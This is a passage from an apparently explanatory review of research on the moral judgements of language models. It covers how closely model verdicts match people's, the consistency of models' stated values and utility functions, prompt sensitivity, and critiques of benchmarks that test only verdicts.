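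The researchers compared the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable with how often a model rated it acceptable. These rates differed by 25 percentage points on average for the GPT models and 28 for the Claude models. The gap was small when nearly all people agreed, but rose to about 34 points for the GPT models when people were almost evenly split.

Much of that rise could come from decisiveness alone. A model that always gave the majority's verdict would be off by 5 points when 95 per cent of people agree and by 45 points when 55 per cent do. The result therefore doesn't establish that models judge divisive cases by different standards. An adviser that approved of a user's behaviour at random 55 per cent of the time, to match that split, also wouldn't help the user much. It could instead tell them that people are split and explain why.

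A survey of research on AI agents, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), describes the same pattern in Takemoto's 2024 study of Moral Machine dilemmas. Large models closely matched people's average preferences but followed them almost without exception, while human answers were more mixed. Reward training with a small β would produce this pattern, but these comparisons don't test whether such training is the cause.

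Russo and colleagues also sorted the reasons that people and models gave into 60 values. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for both, but the top ten made up 82 per cent of the values models mentioned and only 35 per cent of those people mentioned. Autonomy alone accounted for 22 per cent of the models' mentions and 5.5 per cent of people's. Some of this difference is expected because dozens of people with different lives commented on each dilemma. Prompting the models with a sample of the values people mention on the same topic made the models' judgements match people's much more closely and increased the variety of values by 13 per cent.

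Even when a model reaches the same moral verdict as people, it may attribute different motives to the person being judged. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) asked five models from 2024 and 2025 about a physician who either reported fraudulent billing or kept quiet, and compared their answers with those of two groups of people, one of 125 and one of 742. Like people, all five models rated the physician's character higher for reporting the fraud. But the smaller group rated the physician's wish to help others no higher after a report than after silence, and rated hostile motives 0.7 points higher on a six-point scale. The models rated the wish to help 0.7 to 3.5 points higher after a report, with little or no consistent change in their hostility ratings. An agent that explained its verdict by the physician's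 kindness would be giving a reason that these people didn't share.

### Stated values and the advice that follows

Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, tested whether developers can find out how a model will advise people on personal problems by asking about its values. For each request for advice, a model first rated whether good advice should encourage, discourage or be neutral towards each of Schwartz's ten values. It then gave its advice, either immediately or after writing out four steps of reasoning. GPT-4.1 judged which values the advice encouraged or discouraged.

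The table shows how well the advice matched the stated values in 500 scenarios. The score (macro-F1) gives equal weight to the three possible ratings, and a perfect match scores 1.

| Model | Immediate advice | Advice after reasoning | Random ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

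The advice only roughly matched the stated values, and in three of the four models, reasoning first made the match slightly worse. GPT-4o's reasoning often included achievement, power or stimulation when its advice did not, while security and universalism were more likely to carry over into the advice. Correcting the finished advice improved the match more than correcting the reasoning did.

These scores probably exaggerate the problem. The automatic judge agreed only fairly well with human raters, and its mistakes would tend to lower the scores. Advice that didn't address a value counted as neutral, so a model lost points if it answered that security should be encouraged and then gave sensible advice that didn't involve security. People's values are also only weakly to moderately related to what they do. Still, a designer who sets an agent's value weights by giving a language model a questionnaire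 shouldn't expect the model's advice to match those weights closely.

### Consistency in models' own choices

Other researchers have tested whether a utility function fits models' choices. For *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2025) gave 39 models five moral statements in October 2024. One was that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm. In each of 160 rounds, a model picked one combination of answers from a long list. Seror then measured how close each model's choices came to satisfying GARP, the consistency condition from the war dilemma.

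Seven of the 39 models, including the very small Llama 3.2 1B, were more consistent than 95 per cent of simulated random choosers. About two would have passed this test by luck, so the result is some evidence that a few models had fairly stable priorities. The other 32 failed, and Seror acknowledges that even the seven that passed did not fully satisfy GARP. Most people satisfied it in the war dilemma, though they had far fewer options to choose from. One Mistral model's response described its answer as "just a random selection".

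Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found much more consistency. They had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and each pair appeared in both orders. They then fitted a random utility model to the choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of triples were circular, with the first option preferred to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, compared with 25 per cent for random choices. In open-ended questions, the largest models named their highest-utility option over 60 per cent of the time. The fitted utilities also implied that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

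Mazeika and colleagues conclude that large models have value systems of their own, distinct from the reward models used in training. Consistency alone can't establish this, because a model that always chose the country first in the alphabet would also have a perfectly consistent ranking. Mazeika and colleagues also didn't let the models answer that two options were equally good. When *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of lives with a neutral option, GPT-4o consistently valued people from all countries equally. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that 24 models answered questions about their stated preferences with "equal preference" or "depends" between 48 and 100 per cent of the time when those answers were available.

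A ranking that appears only in forced choices might still affect what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for such effects in seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They reproduced the earlier finding: fitted utilities predicted 94 per cent of new choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. Judges who didn't know the outcome preferred the work written for a high-ranked outcome 51 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Urging the models to try hard raised the figure to 77 per cent. This is good evidence that the rankings don't work as incentives, but it leaves open whether they affect other behaviour, since a conscientious person might also write equally well for any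 cause.

Wording can also change a model's moral verdict. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeated a study that had used the trolley and footbridge dilemmas to conclude that reasoning makes models more utilitarian. When the prompt contained only the name of the trolley problem and the question "Should I pull the lever?", GPT-4o answered yes 14 per cent of the time and mostly refused or gave no clear answer. When the prompt included a description of the situation, it answered yes every time. Nine days before the 14 per cent result, the same version of GPT-4o had answered yes to the first prompt 30 per cent of the time.

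GPT-4o-mini almost never said that the user should push the man off the footbridge, but it called pushing him "morally permissible" 92 per cent of the time. Someone could reasonably hold both views, because an act can be permissible without being what a person should do. But GPT-4o-mini also kept answering yes to the trolley problem after Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no", so its answers may not express a view. These findings don't directly test the utilities that Mazeika and colleagues reported, who varied the order of the options and checked their results for robustness. They do show that a model's answers to one prompt on one day are a poor basis for attributing a moral theory to it.

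Consistency matters in a more practical way when an agent uses a language model to estimate its user's utility function. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave short descriptions of what a person wanted in a flight, flat or hotel to six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Suppose a model estimates that the person would pay at most $300 for one flight and $360 for another. If both flights cost $250, it should also estimate that the price of the second could rise by $60 before the person stopped preferring it.

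The models often failed this kind of check. Depending on the model, 42 to 88 per cent of the comparisons showed a clear mismatch, and in 2 to 12.5 per cent the two ways of asking clearly favoured different options. No model's answers all fitted a single utility function, even though the researchers allowed every item its own value and averaged 15 answers to each question. The researchers didn't ask people the same questions, and people might be just as inconsistent. Even so, an agent's recommendation could depend on how its designer phrased the question. Models may be less consistent still on moral questions, because fairness and loyalty are harder to compare than prices.

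### Whether matching verdicts is the right test

Most studies of moral judgement in language models check whether the models reach the same verdicts as people. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers on moral judgement in language models from 2020 to 2025. All but one tested verdicts, and 52 compared them with a set of reference answers. Only 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning, and none tested whether the reasons a model gave were really the basis for its verdict.

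Their first objection is that reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems, so there is often no correct verdict to match. Combining people's judgements can also produce an inconsistent standard. Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A reward model trained on these comparisons would give all three answers the same score, which reflects none of those majorities.

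They also object that a model can reach people's verdicts without being able to reason about morality. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) compare such a model to a system that perfectly predicts people's answers to mathematical questions, including their mistakes, without understanding any mathematics. Haas and colleagues call a related difficulty the *facsimile problem*. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about morality or reproducing patterns in its training data.

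Snoswell and colleagues would instead ask whether a model avoids clearly unreasonable verdicts, gives adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes only understandable mistakes. These criteria suit a general adviser. Their first objection is weaker for an agent that acts for one person, because what that person would choose can serve as the standard even if nobody knows the morally correct answer. Comparing the agent's verdicts with that person's is then a fair test of the as-if reading, as long as the test includes unfamiliar cases. It provides little evidence about the process reading or about whether the agent's explanations are true.

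Kilov and colleagues tested reasoning more directly by asking six models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and members of the public to list what mattered morally in a case, how much it mattered and why. Nearly 600 other people then compared the answers in pairs. On 12 cases from published research, all the models did at least as well as the public. On 12 new cases that mixed the important facts with irrelevant detail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did worse than the public at picking out what mattered. By the study's estimates, people would prefer Claude's list to the human one about 41 per cent of the time.

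The comparison put the models at a slight disadvantage because the researchers had selected the best of several human answers to each case. Professional philosophers did no better than the public, perhaps because ordinary people are good at this task or because the people comparing the answers couldn't recognize expert reasoning. *MoReBench* (2025) uses a more detailed standard, with over 23,000 human-written criteria for judging models' reasoning about 1,000 scenarios. But it too scores what a model writes, and Rakshit and colleagues found that the reasoning a model writes can differ from the advice it then gives.

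A researcher could check a stated reason by removing it from the case. If a model's stated reason for giving a patient the kidney is that she has two children, the researcher can ask again about the same patient without children. If the model still selects her but its stated reason is now her age, its first explanation was at best incomplete. The same test would work on a member of a kidney committee if enough time had passed for them to forget the first case.
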